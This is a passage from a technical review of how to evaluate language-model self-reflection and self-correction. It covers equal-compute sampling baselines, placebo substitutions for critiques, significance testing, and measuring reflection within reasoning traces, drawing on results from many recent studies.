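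These models are now old, but the answer key still helps newer ones. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, told models only whether their first answer was right. This raised accuracy over ordinary self-reflection by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). Some models recovered more answers than a random reshuffle would have, and others fewer.

A correctness signal is legitimate if the deployed system will have it too. For example, a coding assistant can often run unit tests and may use the failures to decide when to retry. The experimenter still has to check what else the signal contains. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026) tested whether AI agents recover better from a rejected request when the error message includes a machine-readable fix. The control messages were supposed to explain the problem in plain English without giving the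 fix. In an early version the two conditions roughly tied, but an audit found that fixes had leaked into the control messages, which helped the baseline and hid the effect. After Canedo removed them, the machine-readable fixes raised task completion by 37 to 40 points on two Anthropic models.

### Giving the baseline the same tokens

Even when no answers leak, a reflection stage may improve results only because the model writes more. Mirzaei controls for this by comparing each method with self-consistency given the same amount of compute. One example is Self-Refine on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

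The first step is to count tokens. Mirzaei counts every token the model generates in Self-Refine's seven calls (one answer, three critiques and three rewrites), including critiques that no user would see. The total averages 2,627 tokens per question, compared with 536 for a single sampled solution.

The comparison requires a curve of the baseline's accuracy against tokens used, which Mirzaei estimates from one pool of samples. The model writes 16 independent solutions to each question. To estimate the accuracy of self-consistency with four samples, a program draws four solutions from the pool, takes their most common answer and adds up their lengths. It repeats the draw 200 times and averages the results, then does the same for other numbers of samples from 1 to 16. In this example, accuracy rises from 67.9% at 536 tokens to 74.4% at 8,578.

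Self-Refine used 2,627 tokens, enough for almost five baseline samples. The baseline was measured at four samples (about 2,140 tokens) and six (about 3,220), and interpolating linearly between them gives an accuracy of 73.0% at Self-Refine's token count. Self-Refine scored 66.7%, which is 6.3 points lower. The interpolation slightly underestimates the baseline, because the true curve flattens as it rises and so runs a little above the straight line.

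The last step is to check whether chance could explain the difference. Both methods answered the same 150 questions, so Mirzaei uses a paired bootstrap, which draws 150 of these questions with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results run from −11.1 to −2.0 points. Testing several methods makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance, so Mirzaei also applies the Holm correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

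Matching compute matters even when a method uses few tokens. *CoRefine* (2026) presents a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the method scored 90.0% with 3.8 million tokens, while a majority vote over 20 samples scored 90.6% with 18.5 million. The method used about a fifth of the tokens, but 3.8 million tokens would also be enough for a vote over about four samples. If that smaller vote already scores close to 90%, the saving comes from stopping at a point where more samples add little accuracy.

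### Seven methods against repeated sampling

Mirzaei compared seven methods on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. No method had access to the answer key. Ordinary step-by-step solving and Plan-and-Solve, in which the model first writes a plan, add no review. In Best-of-N, the model draws eight solutions and picks the best. In multi-agent debate, three copies of the model read each other's solutions, update their own and then vote. The other methods are Self-Refine, Reflexion as published, and a forced version of Reflexion that always reflects and retries three times.

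The 7B model ran only four of the methods, so there are 36 comparisons in all. None was reliably better than repeated sampling with equal compute, and ten were reliably worse, all of which involve a model inspecting its own output. (Parts of the paper still give earlier counts of 28 comparisons and six reliably worse.) The table shows the differences from the baseline in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that is significant after correction within that row's setting.

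| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 |

After correction for all 36 comparisons, only two remain significant: Best-of-N with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500. All 18 differences in the table are negative, and this consistency is further evidence. However, Mirzaei grouped these three methods after seeing the results, and comparisons in the same setting share questions and a baseline. The experiment can typically detect differences of five or six points, so it does not rule out small benefits for an individual method.

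Self-Refine fell behind mostly because it did not improve accuracy, while using the same number of tokens to draw more samples did. In five of the six settings, it was exactly as accurate as one step-by-step solution at temperature 0, so there was no gain from reflection to attribute to extra compute. With the 7B model on MATH-500, both scored 66.7%, though Self-Refine used almost five times as many tokens.

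### Judging eight samples or counting them

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test because the model and a vote can choose from the same eight solutions, so only the selection method differs. Having the model choose takes one extra call, so it uses more compute than voting.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Most common answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
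| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

Counting beat judging significantly in all four settings below 7B. From the smallest model to the largest, counting's lead fell from 8.0 to 2.0 points on GSM8K and from 11.3 to 1.3 points on MATH-500, where it first widened at 3B. At 7B, neither lead was distinguishable from zero.

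The 1.5B model picked the first candidate about three quarters of the time. Always picking the first would be the same as drawing a single sample, and the model's picks scored only slightly better than that, with 71.3% on GSM8K against 70.1% for a single sample. The 3B model's picks on MATH-500 scored 52.0%, below the 55.7% of a single sample.

The gap closed mainly because larger models agreed with the vote more often. On MATH-500, the models overruled the vote on 55, 48 and 24 of the 150 questions as size increased. An override changes accuracy only when exactly one of the two answers is right. The 7B model had six such overrides on MATH-500 and was right on two of them. On GSM8K, it was right on one of five. Judging would be more accurate than voting if the model were right in more than half of these cases, but these samples are too small to give much evidence about whether a larger model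 would be. Better ways of scoring the candidates might also change the result.

### A reflection loop that never ran

The published version of Reflexion retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong. In Mirzaei's runs, the 1.5B model judged all its answers correct on both benchmarks, so it never retried. Each run produced a single solution plus about 30 to 40 tokens of self-assessment.

Reflexion scored 74.0% on GSM8K with the 1.5B model, 3.9 points above the equal-compute baseline, which in this case is a single sample. This was one of the best results in the study. The ordinary step-by-step solution scored 72.0%, but the two-point difference cannot come from reflection, and on MATH-500 Reflexion scored 1.3 points lower than the ordinary solution. When Mirzaei forced the 1.5B model to reflect and retry, its GSM8K score fell to 71.3%, 5.0 points below the baseline that used the same,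 larger amount of compute for sampling.

With the 3B model, the same loop stopped immediately on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions. Tests of any pipeline that determines when to revise should therefore report how often it revises.

### How far the result extends

The models in Mirzaei's study date from 2024 and are much smaller than today's leading models. The study used one judging prompt and a number of rounds fixed in advance, so other prompts or settings could do better. It also covers only mathematics, where answers are easy to compare and count. Voting doesn't work the same way for choosing among eight essays, so the available baseline for open-ended writing is weaker, and self-critique might beat it.

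Counting only generated tokens favours reflection methods because it leaves out the tokens they process when rereading their drafts. Best-of-N processes 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for each token it generates, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for repeated sampling. When Mirzaei counted both input and generated tokens, Best-of-N's deficit for the 3B model on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Sampling also has a latency advantage because samples can run in parallel, whereas each revision has to wait for the previous one.

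Cut-off answers favour the baseline, because a vote can tolerate a few unfinished solutions while a method with only one final answer can't. Mirzaei capped each call at 1,024 tokens, and in the worst case, Reflexion with the 1.5B model on MATH-500, 16% of the answers were unreadable. With the 7B model, 109 of the MATH-500 questions got readable answers from every method. On these, Best-of-N was 2.7 points better than the baseline (p = 0.024), and Self-Refine's deficit shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. This subset leaves out many of the harder questions, so it isn't a fairer test, but the results on it make the finding that no method beats the baseline less certain.

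In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) give each call a fixed window of tokens that must hold everything it reads and writes, so reading more leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens, the question takes 150 and each draft takes 300. A self-consistency sample has 1,850 tokens left for reasoning, and a model revising its own draft has 1,550. In a five-agent debate, each agent reads four drafts and has 650 left.

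Across five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and four tasks, self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings where both used the same window and number of agents. It was significantly better in 57%, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. Its lead averaged 42 points with a 1,200-token window but less than 1 point with 6,000, so a larger window mostly removed the disadvantage of having agents read each other's answers but didn't make debate better than self-consistency. Huang and colleagues had found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where debate scored 83.0% and self-consistency 88.2% with nine responses each.

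Tao and colleagues tested larger models, including Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice mathematics questions, comparing a revision with a fresh attempt at the same question. Revision was not significantly better for any of the five models, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was slightly but significantly worse. Further runs with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 followed the same pattern. Tao and colleagues argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the answer without outside information. That is too strong as a general rule, because extra computation can also reduce uncertainty. For example, a model can check whether a proposed SAT solution works without any outside information.

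Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report the opposite result on models with 20 billion parameters or more. Sequential refinement beat self-consistency in 43 of 45 settings. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six refinement steps and 30.0% with a vote over six samples. However, they match budgets only by capping each step at 4,096 tokens, not by the number of tokens generated. A long solution can be cut off in a separate sample, whereas a refinement step can continue the unfinished reasoning. This probably explains much of the gap, since Qwen reports about 70% for this model on AIME 2025 without a vote.

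On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the differences were smaller. With Kimi-K2, refinement led by 1.1 to 2.5 points. In another test on these questions, Sharma and Chopra forced Qwen3-30B to use its full token budget, which ranged from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and refinement still led by 6.6 to 8.9 points. Short separate samples may again have been at a disadvantage, but refinement could still be the better use of tokens for some larger models.

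Training can also change the comparison. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to verify and refine its own programs. On competitive programming problems, with about 160,000 tokens per problem, sequential refinement solved roughly 49% and parallel generation 45%. A simple vote can't be used on these problems because two correct programs can look entirely different.

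### Auditing the Japanese bar examination result

These controls can help interpret the gain reported in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026). Shin fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on past multiple-choice exams in their original format and tested it on the 2024 exam, which has a pass mark of 93 out of 175. The fine-tuned model averaged 92.3 points over three runs. With self-verification, a second call in which the model checks its answer, it averaged 94.7.

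Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, despite the paper's title. The original model averaged 68.3 points with five worked examples in its prompt, so fine-tuning added 24.0 points and verification added 2.4. Two of the three runs without verification reached the pass mark.

| Control | What the study did |
|---|---|
| Answer key kept out of the loop | Yes. The second call sees only the question and the first answer |
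| Test paper kept out of training | Yes. Shin trained on 2019–2023 and tested on 2024 |
| Separate questions for tuning prompts | None described |
| Equal-compute baseline | No. There is no vote over repeated answers and no token count |
| Format repairs separated from legal corrections | No |
| Repairs and breakages counted | No |
| Repeated runs | Three per system, with averages and ranges |
| Significance test | No |

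The missing baseline would have taken little compute, because both prompts forbid any explanation and the model writes only a few digits per call. Shin could have taken a vote over three answers, or let the model reason briefly before answering once. The study does include a pipeline of four cooperating agents, which averaged 75.7 points at most, but the failure of this more complex system can't substitute for a simple baseline.

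Format corrections could account for part of the gain. Many questions require one digit per statement, and an answer of the wrong length scores nothing. In one of Shin's examples, a model fine-tuned on another dataset answered a three-statement question with "1112", then changed it to "121" during verification. The correct answer was "211", so the second call fixed the length but got two of the three statements wrong. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows how such format repair can be mistaken for self-correction, and splits the change in accuracy into a content part and two format parts. Shin's scoring of this example also needs checking. The verified "121" received one point, but the same answer from the original model received none, which is what the stated marking rule gives.

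The fine-tuned model's reported accuracies, 46.75% and 49.35%, correspond to 36 and 38 right answers out of 77. Even if verification corrected two answers and spoiled none, McNemar's test would give p = 0.5. The repeated runs are more encouraging, because all three verified runs scored higher (94 to 96 points) than all three unverified ones (91 to 93). Verification also raised the original model's score by 8.0 points and that of the model trained on the other dataset by 16.7. The second call probably raises scores on this paper, but the study cannot show whether the gain came from the model recognising its legal errors, repairing its formatting or having another attempt.

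## Replacing one part of the reflection stage at a time

A reflection stage changes several things at once. In the gift-bag problem, the extra calls gave GPT-3.5 more output tokens, its first solution as input, an instruction to find problems, and a critique to use in the revision. Deleting the stage removes all of these, so the change in accuracy can't show which of them mattered.

In an ablation in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a self-critique stage to a revision pipeline raised one mathematics model's score from 65.0% to 67.5% on AMC, a set of competition problems, and from 44.9% to 47.2% on OlympiadBench. The paper presents these gains as a sign that the critique gives useful feedback and does not merely add tokens, but comparing the pipeline with and without the stage cannot distinguish between these explanations.

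The alternative is to keep the reflection stage and replace one part with a placebo that has the same form but lacks the information. An experimenter can drop the diagnostic questions but let the model reflect freely, assign a diagnosis at random, supply a critique written for another problem, or replace the critique with a bare instruction to revise.

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) compares a pipeline that has a critic with one in which the reviser rewrites the same draft without feedback. This separates the effect of the critique from that of a second pass, but it doesn't show whether the critique helps because of its content or only because it adds text. The effect of added text can be large. In *iFlip* (2026), where a model edits a text until a classifier changes its label, random feedback scored higher than no feedback on three of four tasks, most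 clearly on one where the score rose from 0.508 to 0.672. Anyone who compared real feedback only with no feedback would credit its content with a gain that random feedback also produces.

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) therefore requires a method to beat a baseline without the feedback, and then a placebo with the same form. İşcan applied this rule to small code models retrying 40 tasks they had failed. The models passed the visible tests on 10 tasks with prompts built from patterns in earlier errors, and on 12 with placebo prompts.

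### A random diagnosis in conflict forecasting

In Nemkova and Indukuri's six-condition study, a model forecasts whether an armed conflict will escalate. The model receives 60 days of data on the conflict and predicts whether deaths over the next 14 days will exceed 130% of a two-week baseline. The test set has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and the conflict escalated in 65 of them.

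In the full system, the model makes a forecast and then answers five questions about it, including how recent the evidence is and what the best counter-argument would be. Next, it picks a diagnosis, either "confident" or one of six kinds of uncertainty, and a fixed rule turns the diagnosis into an instruction for the revision. For example, the instruction for "conflicting sources" is to compare the sources, and the one for "model ambiguity" is to explore alternative forecasts. None of the instructions brings in new evidence.

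The study measures performance by F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of escalation forecasts that come true, and recall is the share of actual escalations that the model forecasts. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × hits/(2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with each forecast decided by a majority of three runs. The single forecast without reflection caught 25 escalations, missed 40 and raised 90 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 50/(50 + 90 + 40) = 0.278. The counts follow from the published recall and F1.

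| Condition | What follows the first forecast | Escalations caught (of 65) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 25 | 90 | 0.278 |
| No questions | Free reflection | 33 | 124 | 0.297 |
| Generic reflection | Five questions, then stop or compare sources | 33 | 125 | 0.296 |
| Vocabulary only | Questions and a diagnosis, but every doubt leads to comparing sources | 33 | 119 | 0.304 |
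| Random diagnosis | Questions, then the instruction for a randomly chosen diagnosis | 38 | 122 | 0.338 |
| Full system | Questions, then the instruction for the model's own diagnosis | 44 | 123 | 0.379 |

The diagnostic questions added no measurable benefit, and neither did the vocabulary of diagnoses when the diagnosis did not change the instruction. The 95% interval for the questions' effect runs from −0.041 to +0.040, so they may still help slightly. Choosing the diagnosis at random raised F1 by 0.042 over generic reflection, about half of the full system's gain of 0.083, so that half cannot come from the model correctly identifying its own uncertainty.

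The pairwise steps were not statistically significant. McNemar's test gives p = 0.50 for random diagnosis against generic reflection and p = 0.71 for the full system against random diagnosis. With only 65 escalations, the second comparison had about a 7% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The bootstrap interval for the full system's gain of 0.101 over the baseline excludes zero (0.020 to 0.185), but McNemar's test gives p = 0.20.

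McNemar's test compares the number of correct forecasts, and the baseline made more of them than the full system, 180 of 310 against 166. The full system had the higher F1, but F1 ignores correct forecasts of no escalation, so it can rise when a model simply answers "yes" more often. Answering "yes" every time would score 130/375 = 0.347, above every condition except the full system. Under generic reflection, 21% of the escalation forecasts came true, the same as the share of all cases that escalated, so those forecasts were no better than guesses. Under the full system, 26% came true, so it probably did learn a little from the evidence.

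Nemkova and Indukuri repeated the experiment once on GPT-4o, without the no-questions condition. F1 was 0.028 for the baseline, 0.272 for generic reflection, 0.304 for vocabulary only, 0.345 for random diagnosis and 0.328 for the full system, so a random diagnosis did slightly better than the model's own. They report that random diagnosis had a significant advantage over generic reflection (p = 0.025) and conclude that varying the instruction helps. But the published rates imply 162 correct forecasts with random diagnosis and 187 with generic reflection. If the test again compared correct forecasts, as it did for Llama, the significant result is that random diagnosis made more errors. It caught 39 escalations instead of 23, but also raised 122 false alarms instead of 81.

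The full system's lead on Llama may also come from the instruction the model usually received, rather than from matching the instruction to the case. The full system diagnosed "model ambiguity" in 76.5% of cases, so most revisions followed the instruction to explore alternatives. In the vocabulary-only condition, every doubt led to comparing sources. A control that always asked for alternatives would separate these explanations. On 300 cases from 12 other countries, the full system scored 0.280 and generic reflection 0.290, neither significantly above the baseline's 0.260.

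### Critiques written for another problem

In other experiments, the content of the reflection mattered a lot. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses reflections to train a model. Qwen3-8B attempts a problem, learns the outcome and writes a reflection of two to five bullet points. The same model then acts as the teacher, with the reflection at the start of its prompt. Training makes the model without the reflection more likely to choose the tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability. At test time, the model answers without any reflection.

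For the mismatched condition, Liu and colleagues gave the teacher a reflection on a different problem from the same batch, within 10% of the original's length. They also tried fixed generic advice, such as a reminder to verify each step, and a statement of only whether the previous attempt was correct. The table shows the trained model's scores on AIME 2024 and on WebShop, a simulated shopping task.

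| Text the teacher received in training | AIME 2024 | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection on the same problem | 73.3% | 64.7% |
| The same reflection with its sentences reordered | 66.8% | 56.1% |
| Reflection on another problem | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Fixed generic advice | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Outcome only | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| No reflection | 65.8% | 54.2% |

The matched reflections added 7.5 points on AIME, and the mismatched ones added only 0.7. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so those scores are imprecise, but the pattern is the same on WebShop. Reordering the sentences removed most of the gain, which is odd because reordering a short list of bullet points leaves nearly all of its information in place. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of coherent reasoning.

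Training may explain part of the contrast with the forecasting study. When a model revises a single forecast, even an irrelevant instruction can change the answer, and F1 may rise if the change produces more "yes" answers. In *SRPO*, the model has to learn something from the reflection that still helps once the reflection is gone. Irrelevant reflections push the model in different directions on different problems, so their effects should mostly cancel out over a long training run.

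The tasks also differ in how much information the substitution removes. The forecasting system's diagnosis is one of a few labels, and three quarters of the cases received the same one. An *SRPO* reflection averages about 92 tokens and addresses a specific problem. In the paper's example of a matched reflection, the bullet points calculate the answer, the area of a triangle, from its base and height. Replacing that text removes a solution as well as any diagnosis of an error. The model also wrote its reflections after learning the outcome, so the experiment does not test whether it can tell by itself that an answer is wrong.

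A writing experiment in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the two explanations because it measures revision before the reviser receives any training. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts with different kinds of feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 points on WritingBench, where a model scores the writing.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Change in score |
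|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of another draft | +0.55 |
| Trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic's critique of this draft | +1.49 |

The critique's content mattered here even though nobody had trained the reviser to use it. The critic, however, had been rewarded in training for naming a real weakness that this reviser could fix. Revising without any critique produced about two thirds of the gain seen with the untrained critic (0.97 of 1.49 points). Training the critic may therefore matter more than whether the critique is used during training or at inference. The critic was also a separate model, so even the matched result is only indirect evidence about self-evaluation.

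In this experiment, a critique of another draft led to worse results than no critique. That is a reason not to treat it as a neutral placebo, because the gap between matched and mismatched critiques includes any harm the irrelevant text does. *REFLEX* (2026) has a clearer example from Acrobot, a simulated control task in which a critic looks at an image of the current controller's behavior and suggests improvements. To reach its target, the system needed an average of 5.5 calls with the right image, 9.5 with a blank one, 14.7 with an image from a different controller, and about 10.3 with no critic. Comparing only the right and wrong images would suggest that the critic saved 9.2 calls, but it saved 4.8 compared with having no critic.

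Including the first attempt in the prompt can do harm in the same way. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested this on code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using 290 task-model pairs in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. Each method then had four more attempts. The models solved 26 tasks when shown the failing program and facts about which tests it failed, 11 when generic bullet points in the same template replaced the facts, and 8 when shown the failing program alone. The facts clearly helped (p = 0.004), but the models also solved 26 when they started afresh without seeing the program or the facts. The feedback seems only to have made up for the harm of showing the model its failed program. The facts also came from running the code, so this was not intrinsic self-correction.

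### What an instruction to revise does by itself

Some of the harm from reflection comes from the wording of the second prompt. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B review its own answers to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with unit tests. The second prompt asked the model to check for errors and always present the final function in a code block. Accuracy fell from 95.1% after the first call to 66.5% after the second.

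Prajapati and Mohite then varied the prompt and a gate. The gate is a simple program that skips the second call if the first response contains a complete code block, so it involves no self-evaluation.

| Second call | Skipped | Repairs | Breakages | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced rewrite, no gate | 0 | 4 | 51 | 66.5% |
| No forced rewrite, no gate | 0 | 2 | 0 | 96.3% |
| Forced rewrite, gate | 163 | 0 | 1 | 94.5% |
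| Cautious prompt, gate | 163 | 0 | 0 | 95.1% |

Removing the instruction to write out the function eliminated all 51 breakages, even though every answer still went through a second call, so the forced rewrite caused them. Prajapati and Mohite attribute the breakages to the model rewriting working functions out of habit and introducing bugs, but the counts alone don't distinguish new bugs from programs that the scorer failed to extract. Ablating the whole stage would have given the misleading result that self-review lowers this model's score by 29 points.

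The gentler prompt's result is weak evidence that self-review helps, because two repairs could easily be chance and a single call with a slightly different prompt also scored 96.3%. The format gate preserved accuracy only by preventing almost every review. On GSM8K, where restating the final answer takes only a few tokens, the ungated second call repaired five of the 500 answers and broke one. Its replies there averaged 39 tokens, compared with 807 on HumanEval.

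In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B revise 300 solutions to GSM8K problems without a critique. Of the 265 solutions that were correct, the model made 69 wrong, a harm rate of 26%. The scores imply that it corrected 11 of the other 35. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

The same study tested feedback from a separate judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "informed" judge saw everything needed to check the answer, and the "blind" judge lacked some or all of it. On GSM8K, the blind judge saw the solution but not the problem. On HaluEval QA, a set of factual questions, it saw the question but not the source material. The third task, IFEval, tests whether a response meets explicit constraints such as a word limit. Programs scored all the revisions, so no judge assessed the effect of its own feedback.

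| What the reviser received | IFEval, constraints met | HaluEval QA, correct | GSM8K, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| An instruction to revise, with no feedback | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |

On IFEval, the bare instruction helped, repairing 98 constraints and breaking 56. Blind feedback repaired a similar number (90) but broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the broken constraints, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of other changes. In a follow-up on 300 of the responses, the judge could see the user's request but not the constraints, as might happen if they were in a system prompt. Its feedback still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 percentage points.

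On IFEval, the informed judge's feedback scored only about one point higher than the bare instruction, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that it was better. A study that compared only blind and informed feedback would have found an 18-point difference, but most of that difference is harm from the blind judge's complaints.

On GSM8K, by contrast, the bare instruction did far worse than either judge. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model can reread an instruction to check a constraint, but has nothing to consult after finishing an arithmetic solution. Another possible explanation is that the reviser left an answer alone when the judge reported no defect, whereas the bare instruction applied to every answer. Even a poor judge can protect correct solutions by sometimes accepting them. Telling the model to revise only the answers that the judge flagged, without showing it the judge's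 comments, would separate the effect of the verdict from that of the feedback.

The results also depended on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the informed judge, revision improved all three scores, by 7.1 points on a 300-response sample of IFEval, 15.7 on HaluEval and 5.7 on GSM8K. Blind feedback from Haiku still lowered them, by 9.2, 7.3 and 3.7 points. True verdicts from the scoring programs also raised all three scores. Both judges were different models from the reviser, so these results show how feedback affects revision, not whether a model can evaluate its own answers.

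### What each substitution can establish

The table applies only if the original stage improved the score and the test has enough questions to detect a difference. If a substitute leaves the score unchanged in a small test, as in the forecasting study, that is only weak evidence that the replaced part does nothing.

| Replacement | If the score stays about the same | If the score changes |
|---|---|---|
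| Free reflection instead of diagnostic questions | The questions add little. Self-evaluation may still help without them. | A fall means that the questions help, either by guiding self-evaluation or by clarifying the task. |
| Random diagnosis instead of the model's own | The model's diagnosis does not explain the gain. A second pass or a new instruction may. | A fall suggests that the diagnosis carries information, unless the random one does harm. |
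| Critique of another problem | The gain does not depend on evaluating this answer. | A fall means that relevant content helps or irrelevant content harms. A blank critique can separate these. The relevant content may be a new solution and not the detection of an error. |
| Generic advice of similar length | General reminders or extra text can explain the gain. | A fall means that specific feedback adds something, though it may come from outside information. |
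| Bare instruction to revise every answer | The second pass explains the gain, with no evidence that self-evaluation adds to it. | A fall means that the feedback helps or that the verdict protects right answers. Revising only the flagged answers can separate these. |
| Permission to keep the answer instead of a forced rewrite | Forced rewriting does little net harm on this task. | A rise means that the rewriting instruction was costing accuracy, so the earlier score understated what the review could do. |

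## Measuring reflection inside a single reasoning trace

A prompted pipeline reviews its answer in a separate call, so an experimenter can skip that call, reword it or replace its critique. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, checks its work within its trace, the long stretch of reasoning it writes before it answers. Models learn to write these traces through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, or by training on the outputs of other reasoning models. The trace mixes new reasoning with checks and changes of approach, so there is no separate review stage to remove.

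*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows a typical trace on a GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model calculates that she sells 9 eggs for $18. It then writes "Wait, let me double-check my steps", repeats the calculation and gets $18 again. It restates the problem with variables and gets $18 a third time. A researcher who wants to measure what the second and third passes contribute first has to decide where reflection begins.

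### Counting candidate answers

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines reflection as everything in the trace after the first candidate answer. A separate language model reads the problem and the trace line by line and lists every candidate. A line contains a candidate if it states what the problem asks for, or a value one trivial step away. For example, if the problem asks for the last three digits of N and a line gives N = 123456, the candidate is 456. In the egg problem, reflection starts just after the first $18.

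Kang and colleagues then compare each candidate with the one before it, using the same right/wrong groups as for two separate passes. They call a transition confirmatory if a right answer stays right or the same wrong answer appears again, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right.

The study applied this method to eight open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters and collected 3,427 traces from each on five mathematics benchmarks. Human annotators checked 426 of the extracted candidate answers and accepted about 94%. Over 90% of the transitions were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model (the paper's table of average token counts gives a slightly lower range, 15% to 41%). The final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first candidates.

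### Rare corrections can remove many errors

The share of corrective transitions makes reflection look less useful than it is. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.94 candidates per trace, or about 594 transitions per 100 traces. Its accuracy rose from 92.2% for the first candidate to 97.4% for the final answer. This net gain of about five answers per 100 traces cut errors by two thirds, but it requires corrections in fewer than 1% of transitions. The extractor also counts each restatement of an answer as a new candidate, even if the model checked nothing in between.

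A good checker would also produce a high confirmation rate. If 92% of first answers are right, a perfect checker confirms 92% of them. The confirmatory group also includes repeated wrong answers, where the check failed. The recovery and harm rates would separate these cases, but the accuracies give only the net effect.

That effect varied widely between benchmarks. Averaged over the eight models, reflection added 6.0 points on OlympiadBench, 3.8 on MATH-500 and 2.1 on AIME 2025, but only 0.6 on each of AIME 2024 and AMC. Magistral-Small had the largest single gain, rising from 68.9% to 77.5% on OlympiadBench, which cut its errors by more than a quarter. A few points can therefore matter a lot on difficult problems, though the gains were not largest on the hardest benchmarks.

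Answer format may explain part of this pattern. AIME answers are always whole numbers, while answers on OlympiadBench and MATH-500 can be expressions or sets of values. On those two benchmarks, the extractor could record an incomplete first answer, which the scoring program would reject. If the trace later restated the answer in full, that would look like a correction.

### What early stopping costs

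Cutting the trace short tests the value of reflection more directly. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them. When it detected the first one, the system ended the trace and Qwen3-8B wrote its final answer.

| Benchmark | First candidate in a full trace | Stopped at first candidate | Full trace | Tokens saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 28.7% |
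| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 65.0% | 70.8% | 23.2% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 36.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 76.9% | 80.2% | 28.4% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 97.4% | 49.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.7% | 29.9% |

Stopping lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points attributed to reflection in the candidate analysis. The agreement is weaker on individual benchmarks. On OlympiadBench and MATH-500, the stopped model scored higher than its first candidates. This fits the formatting explanation, since the model still writes out a final answer after stopping, but the detector may also have missed some first candidates and stopped the model later. On AIME, stopping lowered accuracy more than expected, perhaps because the detector sometimes stopped the model before it had an answer.

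In a second version, another small model reads only the problem and predicts whether reflection is likely to correct an error. If so, Qwen3-8B is allowed to continue to its third candidate. This reduced the loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%. With other thresholds, the system saved 12.0% of tokens with a loss of 1 point, or 40.7% with a loss of 8.1 points.

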